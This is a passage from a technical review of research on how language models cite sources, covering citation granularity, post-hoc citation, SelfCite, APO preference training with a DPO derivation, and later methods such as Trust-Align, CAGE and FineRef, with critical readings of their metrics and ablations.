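If choosing sources makes a model's answers worse, making citation easier should make them more correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, varied the difficulty by dividing long documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences that a model could cite. The model always saw the whole document, and only the numbering changed. Four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters answered 585 questions at each block size, producing 60,976 statements.

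Small blocks can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. In one example, the first sentence names Alberic III and later sentences describe a family relationship without repeating his name. A model with one-sentence blocks cited only the sentence with the name, which didn't support the model's statement. With larger blocks, a single citation covered all the necessary sentences.

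But larger blocks are also more likely to include the evidence because they contain more text. The researchers therefore counted the sentences cited for each statement (the number of cited blocks times the block size) and compared only statements in the same range, such as 8 to 15 sentences. With this control, citation F1 peaked at blocks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph, in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and range, and it never peaked at the smallest block size. For Llama-3.3-70B in the range of 8 to 15 sentences, citation F1 rose from 37.2 with single-sentence blocks to 66.7 with eight-sentence blocks.

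The size of that gain is open to question because the control matches the amount of text but not the kind of statement. When the model cites blocks of eight sentences, one ordinary citation is enough to reach the range. When it cites single sentences, it has to cite at least eight of them for one statement, which is unusual and may happen mostly when the model is unsure.

The precision rule also favours large blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it supports the statement. Wang and colleagues reply that citation recall doesn't have this bias and usually falls at the largest sizes. Their recall results are good evidence against very large blocks but weaker evidence against single sentences, because recall was highest at the smallest size available in 7 of the 16 combinations. In those cases, the gain from larger blocks came from precision, which the rule inflates.

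Correctness hardly changed. The table compares single sentences with the block size that gave each model its best citations overall, without the control for the amount of text:

| Model | Best block size | Change in citation F1 | Correctness, single sentences | Correctness, best block size | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | +27.8% | 63.1 | 61.7 | −2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | +58.8% | 56.4 | 56.6 | +0.3% |
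| Llama-3.3-70B | 32 | +25.5% | 71.9 | 72.4 | +0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | +18.2% | 59.0 | 61.6 | +4.4% |

This counts against the idea that choosing sources has a large effect on answers by using up a limited capacity. The models became much better at citing, by this measure, and their answers stayed about as correct. Developers can therefore choose a block size to improve citations without much risk to the answers. However, the models had to cite in every setting, so the results would not show whether writing any citations at all makes answers worse by a fixed amount. The prompt also always included the document with the answer.

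Larger blocks may make citations harder to use, since a reader has to search a paragraph for one fact, but the researchers did not measure this. They note that single-sentence citations can be just as tiresome, because when models cited 8 to 15 sentences for one statement, only 30–39% of those sentences were relevant.

### Citing after the answer is written

Post-hoc citation can't interfere with writing the answer, because the model finishes the text before any citation appears. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared it with one-pass citation, where the model cites as it writes, on four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. Two librarians with experience in checking AI citations judged 100 outputs for each method and dataset. They gave post-hoc systems 78% for "answer correctness" and one-pass systems 69%.

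"Answer correctness" has an unusual meaning here. Judges gave an answer a 1 if the cited sources supported all its claims and a 0 otherwise, without comparing it with a reference answer. The 78% and 69% therefore measure something close to citation recall, and the difference between them is not direct evidence that one-pass citation makes answers worse.

The trade-off that Saxena and colleagues report is also a different one, between "citation correctness" and "coverage". The first is a citation F1 score calculated by comparing the answer's citations with a list of correct ones. The second is the share of the correct citations that appear in the answer. The fairest comparison in their data is between the two systems that use standard retrieval:

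| Dataset | Citation correctness, one-pass | Citation correctness, post-hoc | Coverage, one-pass | Coverage, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

The post-hoc system has higher coverage on all four datasets and lower citation correctness on three. This trade-off is hard to interpret because coverage and citation recall have almost the same definition but very different values. On LongBench-Cite, the post-hoc system has a recall of 8.8 and a coverage of 78.0.

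The human ratings are also averages over several methods, and one of the "post-hoc" methods was a prompt that told the model to answer and add citations in a single response. The nine-point difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

*VeriCite* (2025) has more useful evidence on separating answering from citing. Its system writes a first answer, selects supporting evidence from the passages, checks the statements from both steps with an entailment model, and then writes the final answer. In tests on ASQA, removing the check barely affected correctness but made the citations much worse. Removing either the first answer or the selection of evidence lowered correctness substantially.

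### Changing only the citations

SelfCite separates choosing citations from writing the answer. It takes an answer that a model has already written with citations and replaces the citations without changing the text. For each statement, the same model proposes up to ten alternative sets of sentences to cite, and SelfCite keeps the set with the highest reward.

The reward comes from the model's own probabilities. Let $r$ be the statement, $C$ the whole document and $E$ the cited sentences:

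$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the model would still write the statement given only the cited sentences. The second term is low if the model would be unlikely to write it with those sentences removed. A good citation is therefore both sufficient and necessary for this model to write the statement.

For example, a model might give the sentence "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup" a probability of 0.8 when it has only passage 1 and 0.2 when it has only passages 2 and 3 (the probabilities here are invented). The reward for citing passage 1 is then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the probability is 0.1 with only passage 2 and 0.8 with only passages 1 and 3, the reward for citing passage 2 is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so the system cites passage 1.

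Chuang and colleagues applied this to the Llama model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to cite. Average citation F1 on long documents rose from 73.8 to 77.5. In one case, a statement in a summary drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The original citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305, and the replacement fixed both errors.

When the researchers always chose the longest citation instead, F1 on HotpotQA rose only from 64.1 to 65.1, compared with 68.8 when they used the reward, so the gain did not come simply from citing more text. They also trained the model to prefer the better citations, using pairs of answers that differed only in their citations. Citation F1 reached 77.9 without reranking, and correctness stayed about the same, at 69.8 compared with 69.6.

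The reranking can't lower or raise correctness, because it doesn't change the text. If the model left France out of its list of hosts, France is still missing. If it copied an error from a passage, the error remains, and the system will probably cite that passage.

New citations also cannot repair every attribution hallucination. They help when the model had the right evidence but cited the wrong sentence. When no passage supports a claim, as with the United States in the World Cup answer, any citation for it is bad. Reranking cannot undo whatever harm one-pass writing does, because the model wrote each sentence with its earlier citations already in the text.

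## Can preference training reduce both kinds of hallucination?

Unlike SelfCite's reranking, preference optimization can change an answer's text as well as its citations. The model trains on pairs of outputs and learns to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Li and colleagues used this method to build APO and concluded that it "helps to deal with" both kinds of hallucination. APO did raise both scores on ASQA, but whether it reduced both kinds of hallucination is less clear, because they published error counts only for the finished model.

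### How APO makes its training data

APO starts from the base version of Llama-2-13B and trains it in two stages. The first stage, called post-training, uses ordinary next-word prediction to teach the model to answer from passages and cite them. Its 6,330 examples come from three existing collections of cited answers: 3,508 from EVIGSE, 1,916 from HAGRID and 906 from ExpertQA.

The second stage uses preference pairs. Paying people to compare answers is expensive, so Li and colleagues had the model write both sides of each pair. They took 27,103 prompts from seven collections of questions and instructions and produced 95,263 pairs, or about 3.5 per prompt, as follows:

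1. A search program retrieves Wikipedia passages for the prompt, and the post-trained model writes a cited answer.
2. A critic labels each passage as relevant or not, and each citation as supporting its sentence or not. The critic is the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model that Asai and colleagues trained to make these judgments.
3. The procedure keeps every sentence whose cited passages are all relevant, along with the sentences before it.
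4. The search program fetches 100 more passages, and the critic's scores pick out ten irrelevant ones.
5. The model writes new versions of the sentence, some good and some deliberately bad, to follow the same opening text.

What it writes in the last step depends on whether the original sentence had full support:

| Original sentence | Preferred version | Rejected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | Written from the cited passages and any others that the critic thinks support it | One written from irrelevant passages, and one written from the good passages with an instruction to make an error |
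| Not fully supported | Written from the revised set of cited passages | One written from the remaining passages with an instruction to make an error |

The error instructions specify faults from Li and colleagues' taxonomy, such as fabrication or omission. In the World Cup example, suppose the model has written its sentence on Mexico and the next sentence is "Italy hosted the 1990 World Cup [2]." The preferred version would be a similar sentence based on passage 2. The version based on irrelevant passages might be the true but useless statement that a match lasts 90 minutes. The version with a deliberate error might name Spain as the host and still cite passage 2.

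Some labels will be wrong because they depend on how the model wrote each sentence, and a 13-billion-parameter model can make a mistake even when asked for a good sentence.

On the other hand, the critic that labels APO's data is a different model from TRUE, which scores APO's citations. Aly and colleagues tried several entailment models when training their system, CaLF. Citation F1 was disproportionately high when the same model was used for training and scoring, probably because CaLF had learned that model's biases. APO is less exposed to this problem than AGREE, which used TRUE for both training and scoring.

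### From preferences to a loss

Developers used to train on preferences mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they trained a separate reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on preferences without a reward model. APO is based on this method, known as DPO.

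The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ an output, $r(x,y)$ its reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For any given reward, the best model is

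$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This multiplies the old probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible output. But one can solve the equation for the reward. Let $\rho(y)$ be the log-ratio of an output, $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive if the output has become more likely than it was. With $\rho^*$ as the log-ratio for the best model, the reward is

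$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\,\rho^*(y) + \log Z(x)\,]$$

A model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Both outputs respond to the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then means minimising

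$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio for the model with its current parameters.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio for the sentence naming Italy is +2, so the model gives it about 7.4 times its old probability. The log-ratio for the sentence naming Spain is −1, so its probability has fallen to about 37% of what it was. With $\beta = 0.1$, the usual value in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were 0.

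Each pair also has a weight in training, equal to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.43 here. If the model had ranked the two sentences the wrong way round by the same margin, the weight would be 0.57, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's text degenerate.

### One comparison for each sentence

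DPO usually compares whole responses. Li and colleagues wanted feedback on each sentence, because an answer can have good sentences next to bad ones. A model writes sentences in sequence, so the probability of a response is a product:

$$\pi(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(s_i \mid s_{<i}) \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \log \pi(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(s_i \mid s_{<i})$$

Their derivation mistakenly adds the sentence probabilities at this point instead of multiplying them. If two sentences have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the response has a probability of 0.2, but adding them would give 0.9. The mistake doesn't affect later steps, because the next line has the sum of logarithms that follows from the product.

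Li and colleagues then average over the $n$ sentence pairs. They omit $-\log\sigma$ from their formula to save space. Applied to each pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\rho_\theta(s_i^w) - \rho_\theta(s_i^l)\,]\big) \right]$$

Here $s_i^w$ and $s_i^l$ are the preferred and rejected versions of sentence $i$, each given the text before it. Suppose a response has two sentence pairs, and the model ranks one correctly by a margin of 0.9 and the other wrongly by 0.3. A whole-response comparison adds the margins to get 0.6 and gives both pairs a weight of 0.35, so the correctly ranked pair lowers the weight on the wrongly ranked one. Separate comparisons give them weights of 0.29 and 0.57, so the pair that needs correcting gets about twice the weight of the other.

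### Why APO repeats its earlier lessons

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the example they were +2 and −1, but −1 and −4 would give the same loss, even though the good sentence's probability would have fallen by almost two thirds. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this kind of fall *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability goes to other outputs that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

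APO's pairs look especially prone to displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the preferred and rejected outputs as an important cause, and in APO the same model writes both sentences to follow the same text, often from the same passages. If "Italy" and "Spain" both became less likely, the model might name a third country.

Li and colleagues worried about a related problem, overfitting. In their labels, one sentence always beats the other, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the pull towards the old model becomes too weak to stop that growth. To counter this, they use *experience replay*, which adds the ordinary next-word loss on examples from the first stage at regular intervals during training. This directly raises the probability of good cited answers, so it should also limit displacement, but their ablation study doesn't include a version without replay.

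### What happened to the scores

Comparing APO with the same model after post-training isolates the effect of the second stage:

| Model | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | StrategyQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 36.6 | 63.5 | 30.4 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
| APO | 40.5 | 71.2 | 39.6 | 13.5 | 25.2 |

Citation F1 rose by 7.0 to 9.2 points on all three datasets. Correctness rose by 3.9 points on ASQA but by only 0.5 on ELI5, about as much as the few-shot baseline varies between runs, so it is safer to treat ELI5 correctness as unchanged. That is still better than Self-RAG and AGREE, which both lost correctness on ELI5.

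Li and colleagues report that APO was more correct than every baseline on all three datasets, but some of the leads are tiny. APO beat few-shot prompting by 13.5 to 13.4 on ELI5 and AGREE by 40.5 to 39.4 on ASQA. The StrategyQA accuracy scores aren't strictly comparable, because APO was tested on 490 questions, while AGREE and few-shot prompting were tested on 460.

APO did much worse on list questions. *Think&Cite* (2024), which uses APO as a baseline for a later system, reports a recall-5 of 15.4 for it on QAMPARI, with a citation recall of 17.5 and a citation precision of 19.3. Few-shot prompting with Llama-2-13B had a recall-5 of 21.0 and a citation recall of 10.2. APO therefore had better citation recall than this baseline but found fewer of the correct answers, which is the trade-off it was meant to remove. Its citation recall was also far below AGREE's 51.4. The format may be part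 of the problem, since APO learned to write and compare sentences, and a QAMPARI answer is a list of names.

Format mattered on ASQA too. Li and colleagues tried replacing the five full passages with summaries of the top ten, or with short extracts from them, and ran Llama-2-13B-Chat on the same inputs:

| Input | Chat model, correctness | Chat model, citation F1 | APO, correctness | APO, citation F1 |
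|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 32.6 | 55.8 | 40.5 | 71.2 |
| Ten summaries | 42.9 | 54.2 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Ten extracts | 41.3 | 54.6 | 42.3 | 54.5 |

With summaries, APO gained 2.2 points of correctness and lost 14.3 points of citation F1. The chat model's citations hardly changed, so the shorter texts are not inherently much harder to cite. APO apparently learned to cite full passages well, but that skill didn't transfer to summaries. With ten extracts, the trained model only matched an off-the-shelf chat model on citations and scored one point higher on correctness.

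### Which bad examples helped

Li and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributed by retraining the model without it and testing the result on ASQA. Their table labels the scores from before preference training "Our Method", which makes every removal look like an improvement. IPO, SLiC and KTO are other published loss functions for learning from preferences.

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
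|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 36.6 | 63.5 |
| Full APO | 40.5 | 71.2 |
| Without fabrications | 40.4 | 67.3 |
| Without mistaken synthesis | 40.2 | 71.2 |
| Without omissions | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| Without ASQA questions | 38.8 | 69.4 |
| Whole-response comparison | 38.9 | 67.1 |
| IPO loss | 39.9 | 70.9 |
| SLiC loss | 40.1 | 70.8 |
| KTO loss | 39.8 | 70.5 |

Fabrications mattered most for citations. Leaving them out lowered citation F1 by 3.9 points, half of the total gain, but barely reduced correctness. Li and colleagues' formal definitions help explain this, since a fabricated sentence is above all one that its source doesn't support. Their classification of fabrication as generation hallucination might have suggested a larger effect on correctness than on citations.

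The omission examples had the clearest effect on correctness, as one would expect, since they teach a model not to leave things out. Removing them lowered correctness by 1.4 points, though a difference of that size from one training run could be partly luck. The mistaken-synthesis examples made almost no difference. Li and colleagues say these examples helped under human evaluation, but the evaluation they refer to covered only the finished system, not a version trained without them.

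Li and colleagues report no version of APO trained without the irrelevant but supported sentences, which are the only bad examples they trace to attribution hallucination. The study therefore can't show whether APO needs examples of both kinds of error.

In the other rows, the exact loss matters little. All four sentence-by-sentence or alternative losses came within 0.7 points of one another on both measures. On ELI5, IPO had slightly better citations than APO's own loss (25.6 against 25.2), with the same correctness. It is less clear how widely the method applies, because the preference data included 2,333 questions from ASQA's training set. They don't overlap with the test questions, but without them the gain in correctness shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.2.

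### Training on the good sentences alone

The most revealing comparison is with the control described earlier, in which Li and colleagues fine-tuned the post-trained model on the preferred sentences alone, by next-word prediction:

| Training after the first stage | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 63.5 | 13.0 | 18.2 |
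| Preferred sentences only | 29.0 | 61.4 | 10.6 | 32.5 |
| APO | 40.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 25.2 |

On ELI5, the control had much better citations than APO but recovered about a fifth fewer of the reference claims. This is one of the clearest examples of the trade-off, because both used the same starting model and preferred sentences. On ASQA, the control was worse than APO on both measures. Its citation recall rose slightly, from 65.0 to 66.7, but precision fell from 62.1 to 56.8.

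Negative examples may keep answers complete. The preferred sentences show the model what support looks like, while the rejected ones also show that a supported sentence can be useless or leave out the point. But the omission examples can explain only a little of the effect, because APO without them still scored 39.1 on ASQA, 10.1 points above the control. If negative examples account for the gap, most of it must come from training on negative examples of any kind.

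Research on other tasks makes it plausible that preference training can reduce both kinds of hallucination. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They then chose the option that was likely under the first copy and unlikely under the second. Training on right answers alone raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 60% to 66%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%.

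Plausible wrong answers helped most, which supports Li and colleagues' decision to leave out sentences that are both irrelevant and unsupported. Hamdan and Yuret also found that training on right answers hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. But they used a multiple-choice test, and their pair of models can't easily write text. Wrong options in such tests may have a recognisable style, which would make them easier to spot than a false sentence in an answer.

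*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) offers a possible mechanism. It discusses an experiment in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, worked as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. When training makes a wrong answer less likely, its probability moves to alternatives the model already favoured. If the same holds for citations, negative examples would remove unsupported sentences without changing the model's other habits, including how much it writes, whereas imitation changes those habits too. Nobody in that work tested citations, though, and likelihood displacement shows that the probability can also move to bad answers.

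The format of the training examples may also explain the result. Each preferred example is a single sentence that follows some earlier text, so a model that imitates these examples may learn to write one well-supported sentence and stop. That would lower correctness and could easily raise citation F1 on a dataset as hard as ELI5. APO is less likely to teach the model to stop early because it compares two sentences that both end in the same place. It also uses experience replay, which includes complete answers, and a penalty for moving away from the old model. Li and colleagues mention neither for the control.

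The control therefore differs from APO in more than its lack of bad examples. Giving the control the same replay and comparing the length of the answers would show how much the bad examples contribute. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on summarising forum posts, a similar control, fine-tuned only on the preferred summaries, did not improve much on its starting model, while DPO did. That supports learning from pairs in general, but it does not show what makes answers complete.

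### The errors that remained

Li and colleagues' review of 50 flagged responses, all from ASQA, gives a finer breakdown of the errors left after training:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Attribution hallucination | 26.4% |
| Fabrication | 48.4% |
| Omission | 18.7% |
| Mistaken synthesis | 6.5% |

The percentages would fit about 91 errors, of which 24, 44, 17 and 6 belonged to the four types.

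These are shares of the errors that remained after preference training, and there is no such count for the model before it. If a sample of the same size from the earlier model had contained 90 attribution hallucinations, 60 fabrications and the same numbers of the other two types, training would have reduced both of the larger types, even though the share of fabrications would have risen from 35% to 48%. If the earlier sample had contained only 10 attribution hallucinations, the same final table would mean that training had increased that error.

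Even a matching count of 50 flagged responses from the earlier model wouldn't show whether training reduced both kinds of hallucination, because a sample of only faulty responses doesn't show how many responses had no fault. Reviewers would need to compare answers to the same random questions from before and after training, checking each sentence against both its source and the facts.

The rise in citation F1 is the best evidence that preference training reduces attribution hallucinations. The only evidence that it reduces generation hallucinations is the rise in ASQA correctness, a score that doesn't count false statements.

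### Copying citations onto uncited sentences

APO has one more step, which involves no training. After the model finishes an answer, a program gives each uncited sentence the citations of the next cited sentence. Uncited sentences at the end of the answer stay as they are.

Copying a citation marker to an earlier uncited sentence is reasonable, because writers often put one reference after several sentences from the same source. Suppose a model writes, "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup. Argentina won it [1]." If passage 1 supports both sentences, copying the marker to the first raises citation recall from 1/2 to 1 and citation F1 from 2/3 to 1. The added marker helps the reader find the source but doesn't change the model's claims.

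In other answers, copying the citation introduces an error. Given "Mexico hosted the 1986 World Cup. Italy hosted the 1990 World Cup [2].", the program would make the sentence about Mexico cite a passage about Italy. That sentence had no citation before, so the program would have created an attribution hallucination.

The scoring rules are lenient about copied citations. Gao and colleagues give any uncited sentence a citation recall of 0, so adding a copied citation to one can't lower recall, though it can lower precision. For example, an answer might have ten sentences, eight of them with one citation each, and six of those citations might be correct. Recall is then 6/10, precision is 6/8 and F1 is 0.67. If the program adds a copied citation to each of the other two sentences and one is correct, recall and precision are both 7/10. F1 rises to 0.70, even though the number of attribution hallucinations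 rises from two to three. When each sentence has at most one citation, F1 rises whenever copied citations are correct at least half as often as the model's own.

Some sentences also don't need a source, such as one that only says the question has two possible answers. Gao and colleagues found such sentences rare in the outputs they examined. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports, after a review of its own results, that "not all statements necessarily require citations". A program that adds a citation wherever one is missing would add them to these sentences too.

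Li and colleagues give no scores without the step, so it is uncertain how much it helped APO. They describe it only for the final model, so it could account for part of the gain over post-training. The scores make that less likely. Uncited sentences lower citation recall relative to precision, but recall is slightly higher than precision on all three datasets, both before and after preference training. Either the post-trained model left few sentences uncited, or the step was applied to it too.

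The comparison with other systems is more doubtful. AGREE's recall on ASQA was 64.0 and its precision 66.8, so the same copying program could raise its score too. Aly and colleagues ran a similar test on their own system, replacing every citation with passage 1, and separately with all the passages, to see how purely mechanical changes affected the scores. Scoring APO with and without the copying, and AGREE with it, would show how much of APO's 5.8-point lead in citation F1 comes from the training.

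## Have later training methods improved both measures?

Since APO, researchers have tried several ways to improve citations without losing correct answers. Some train the model to recognise when it should not answer. Others have it correct a draft, or reward it for citations only when the answer is right. Several of these methods improve both answer correctness and citation quality on ASQA. Results are less consistent on harder questions or with stronger models.

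### Preference pairs that include refusals

APO's preference pairs compare one sentence of an answer with another, so they don't teach the model when to refuse to answer. Song and colleagues included refusals in Trust-Align, a 2024 training set of about 19,000 preference pairs.

The researchers took about 10,000 questions from the training sets of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 and matched each with several sets of documents. Some sets contained the answer, and others contained only similar documents that lacked it. If the documents supported an answer, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response by combining the reference facts with the correct citations. If they didn't, the preferred response was a fixed refusal. In the World Cup example, if the model had only passage 3, the preferred response would be a refusal and the rejected response would be "The United States hosted the 1994 World Cup", even though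 that is true.

The rejected responses were real mistakes, whereas APO's model made many of its errors on instruction. Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the source datasets and collected 40,985 faulty responses from it. A response could have more than one fault:

| Fault | Responses |
|---|---|
| Missing reference facts | 14,783 |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 13,067 |
| Superfluous citations | 12,656 |
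| Citations that don't support the statement | 9,592 |
| Refusing an answerable question | 8,786 |

They kept the worst half and trained nine models on the pairs with DPO. The trained models had higher citation F1 than competing methods in 24 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Trust-Score's answer score, which counts only facts that the passages support, rose for all nine models on QAMPARI but for only five on ELI5 and two on ASQA.

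Song and colleagues argue that the results are mixed because facts from memory inflate the other methods' scores. But memory can raise this answer score only when the passages contain the same fact, so the models that lost points must have left out facts they could have cited or refused questions they could have answered.

### Deciding what to say before writing it

CAGE, a 2026 system from Yan and colleagues, separates choosing the evidence from writing the answer. One model reads the question and five passages and produces a map that lists each point the answer should make and the passages that support it. A second model turns each point into a sentence with the citations from the map. If the map has no points, the system refuses to answer.

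Yan and colleagues argue that this makes citing easier because a model that writes and cites together must choose among many possible citation assignments. With $n$ passages, a claim can cite any of $2^n - 1$ combinations, so $m$ claims allow up to $(2^n - 1)^m$ assignments. Three claims and five passages give $31^3$, or 29,791. The map reduces these to one assignment, but the first model still has to find the right one.

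In CAGE, Qwen3.5-9B makes the map and Qwen-2.5-7B writes the answer. Both models were trained by ordinary fine-tuning, without preference pairs. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the training data, about 7,800 maps and 2,300 answers. The table shows the answer score followed by citation F1 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Method | ASQA | ExpertQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 58.9 / 75.5 | 36.3 / 56.1 | 28.3 / 44.1 |
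| Trust-Align | 55.0 / 83.6 | 25.6 / 62.7 | 24.3 / 47.0 |
| CAGE | 61.0 / 85.3 | 33.1 / 80.0 | 31.3 / 53.4 |

Compared with few-shot prompting, Trust-Align shows the trade-off on all three datasets, while CAGE improves both measures on ASQA and ELI5 but loses 3.2 points of answer score on ExpertQA. CAGE beats Trust-Align on both measures on all three datasets, and also does so with three smaller Qwen models. With four Llama models, CAGE has a higher answer score than Trust-Align in all twelve comparisons but a lower citation F1 in five.

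The comparison favours CAGE because it relies heavily on a 9-billion-parameter map model, even when the model that writes the answer is far smaller. Yan and colleagues also tried map models of the same size as the answer model. On ELI5, CAGE's Trust-Score was then 33.1, 41.8 and 44.0 for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models, slightly below Trust-Align's 36.2, 43.0 and 45.0. The map still seems useful. When the researchers kept the selected passages but removed the links between passages and points, Trust-Score on ASQA fell from 69.9 to 52.6 for the 1.5B answer model.

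CAGE's results with two strong commercial models show a large trade-off:

| Model | Dataset | Answer score, alone → with CAGE | Citation F1, alone → with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ASQA | 66.2 → 61.4 | 70.7 → 92.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ASQA | 70.5 → 65.3 | 73.2 → 94.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ExpertQA | 46.7 → 32.9 | 49.8 → 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ExpertQA | 47.7 → 36.7 | 53.8 → 90.9 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise the rise of 7 to 14 points in Trust-Score. This score is an average of the answer, citation and refusal scores, and it rose even where the answer score fell because the other two improved by more. On ASQA, the five passages did not support 38.0% of the individual facts in GPT-5.5's answers without CAGE, compared with 7.2% with it.

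The map probably causes the lost points. The map model leaves out supporting evidence in 15.4% of cases, and the writer can't easily recover it. A weak writer gains more from the map than it loses, but GPT-5.5 can find many of the missing facts by reading the passages itself. The map also determines when the system refuses, which is why GPT-5.5 and Claude have the same refusal scores with CAGE (70.09 on ASQA and 71.74 on ExpertQA).

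### Correcting a draft

In FineRef, Peng and colleagues have the model write a cited answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage doesn't support the sentence) or irrelevant (the citation doesn't help answer the question), and then write a corrected answer.

The training protects correctness by requiring both measures to improve. GPT-4o wrote the first corrections, and Peng and colleagues kept one only if it met all of these conditions:

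- a citation score of at least 0.8
- an answer score of at least 0.45
- a higher score than the draft on both measures

A correction that improved the citations by deleting a correct host would therefore fail. The model then produced more examples, which had to pass the same test. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for labelling citations accurately, reaching minimum scores on both measures, and writing corrections that were at least as good as the draft on both.

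The table gives results for MistralOrca, the 7-billion-parameter model that Aly and colleagues used for CaLF:

| Method | ASQA correctness | ASQA passage-grounded | ASQA citation F1 | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 passage-grounded | ELI5 citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 40.2 | 31.9 | 55.6 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 43.3 |
| CaLF | 41.7 | 34.5 | 81.5 | 18.4 | 13.1 | 73.1 |
| FineRef | 43.1 | 36.5 | 84.9 | 21.4 | 15.7 | 76.3 |

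FineRef improves on few-shot prompting in every column. On ELI5, the gain of 0.6 in ordinary correctness is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the gain of 3.2 in passage-grounded correctness is not. The model seems to have replaced facts from memory with facts from the passages, since the part of its ELI5 score that the passages did not support fell from 8.3 points to 5.7. Llama-2-7B-Chat's passage-grounded correctness also rose, from 25.7 to 32.1 on ASQA and from 10.8 to 13.5 on ELI5.

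The same trade-off appears when the training data change. When tested on ELI5, a version of FineRef trained on ASQA scored higher on ordinary correctness than the version trained on ELI5 itself (23.6 against 21.4), but lower on passage-grounded correctness (13.4 against 15.7) and citation F1 (59.1 against 76.3). Training on ELI5 therefore lowers ordinary correctness while raising citation quality, but it improves both measures if correctness counts only supported facts.

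On ASQA, the correction step improved both measures. The trained model's first drafts scored 38.6 for correctness and 77.4 for citation F1, and its corrected answers scored 43.1 and 84.7. Compared with few-shot prompting, the drafts showed the familiar trade-off, with much better citations but correctness 1.6 points lower. Passage-grounded correctness rose from 30.3 to 36.5 between draft and correction, so the model was adding supported facts as well as repairing citations.

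Peng and colleagues also trained a version that didn't label irrelevant citations. Correctness fell by 3.5 points and citation F1 by 3.1. This supports their argument that a model needs to learn which supported statements are useful. APO also tried to teach this with its irrelevant but supported sentences. FineRef's drawback is the extra computation, since the model has to write each answer twice and assess its citations in between.

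### Filtering sentences without training

*VeriCite* also starts from a draft, but it needs no training. To select supporting evidence, the model considers each passage separately and, if it looks useful, writes an answer from that passage alone. TRUE then discards every unsupported sentence from the draft and the separate answers, and the model combines the rest. The separate answers help preserve correctness because they can supply facts that the draft missed.

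The table compares few-shot prompting with VeriCite on the same models:

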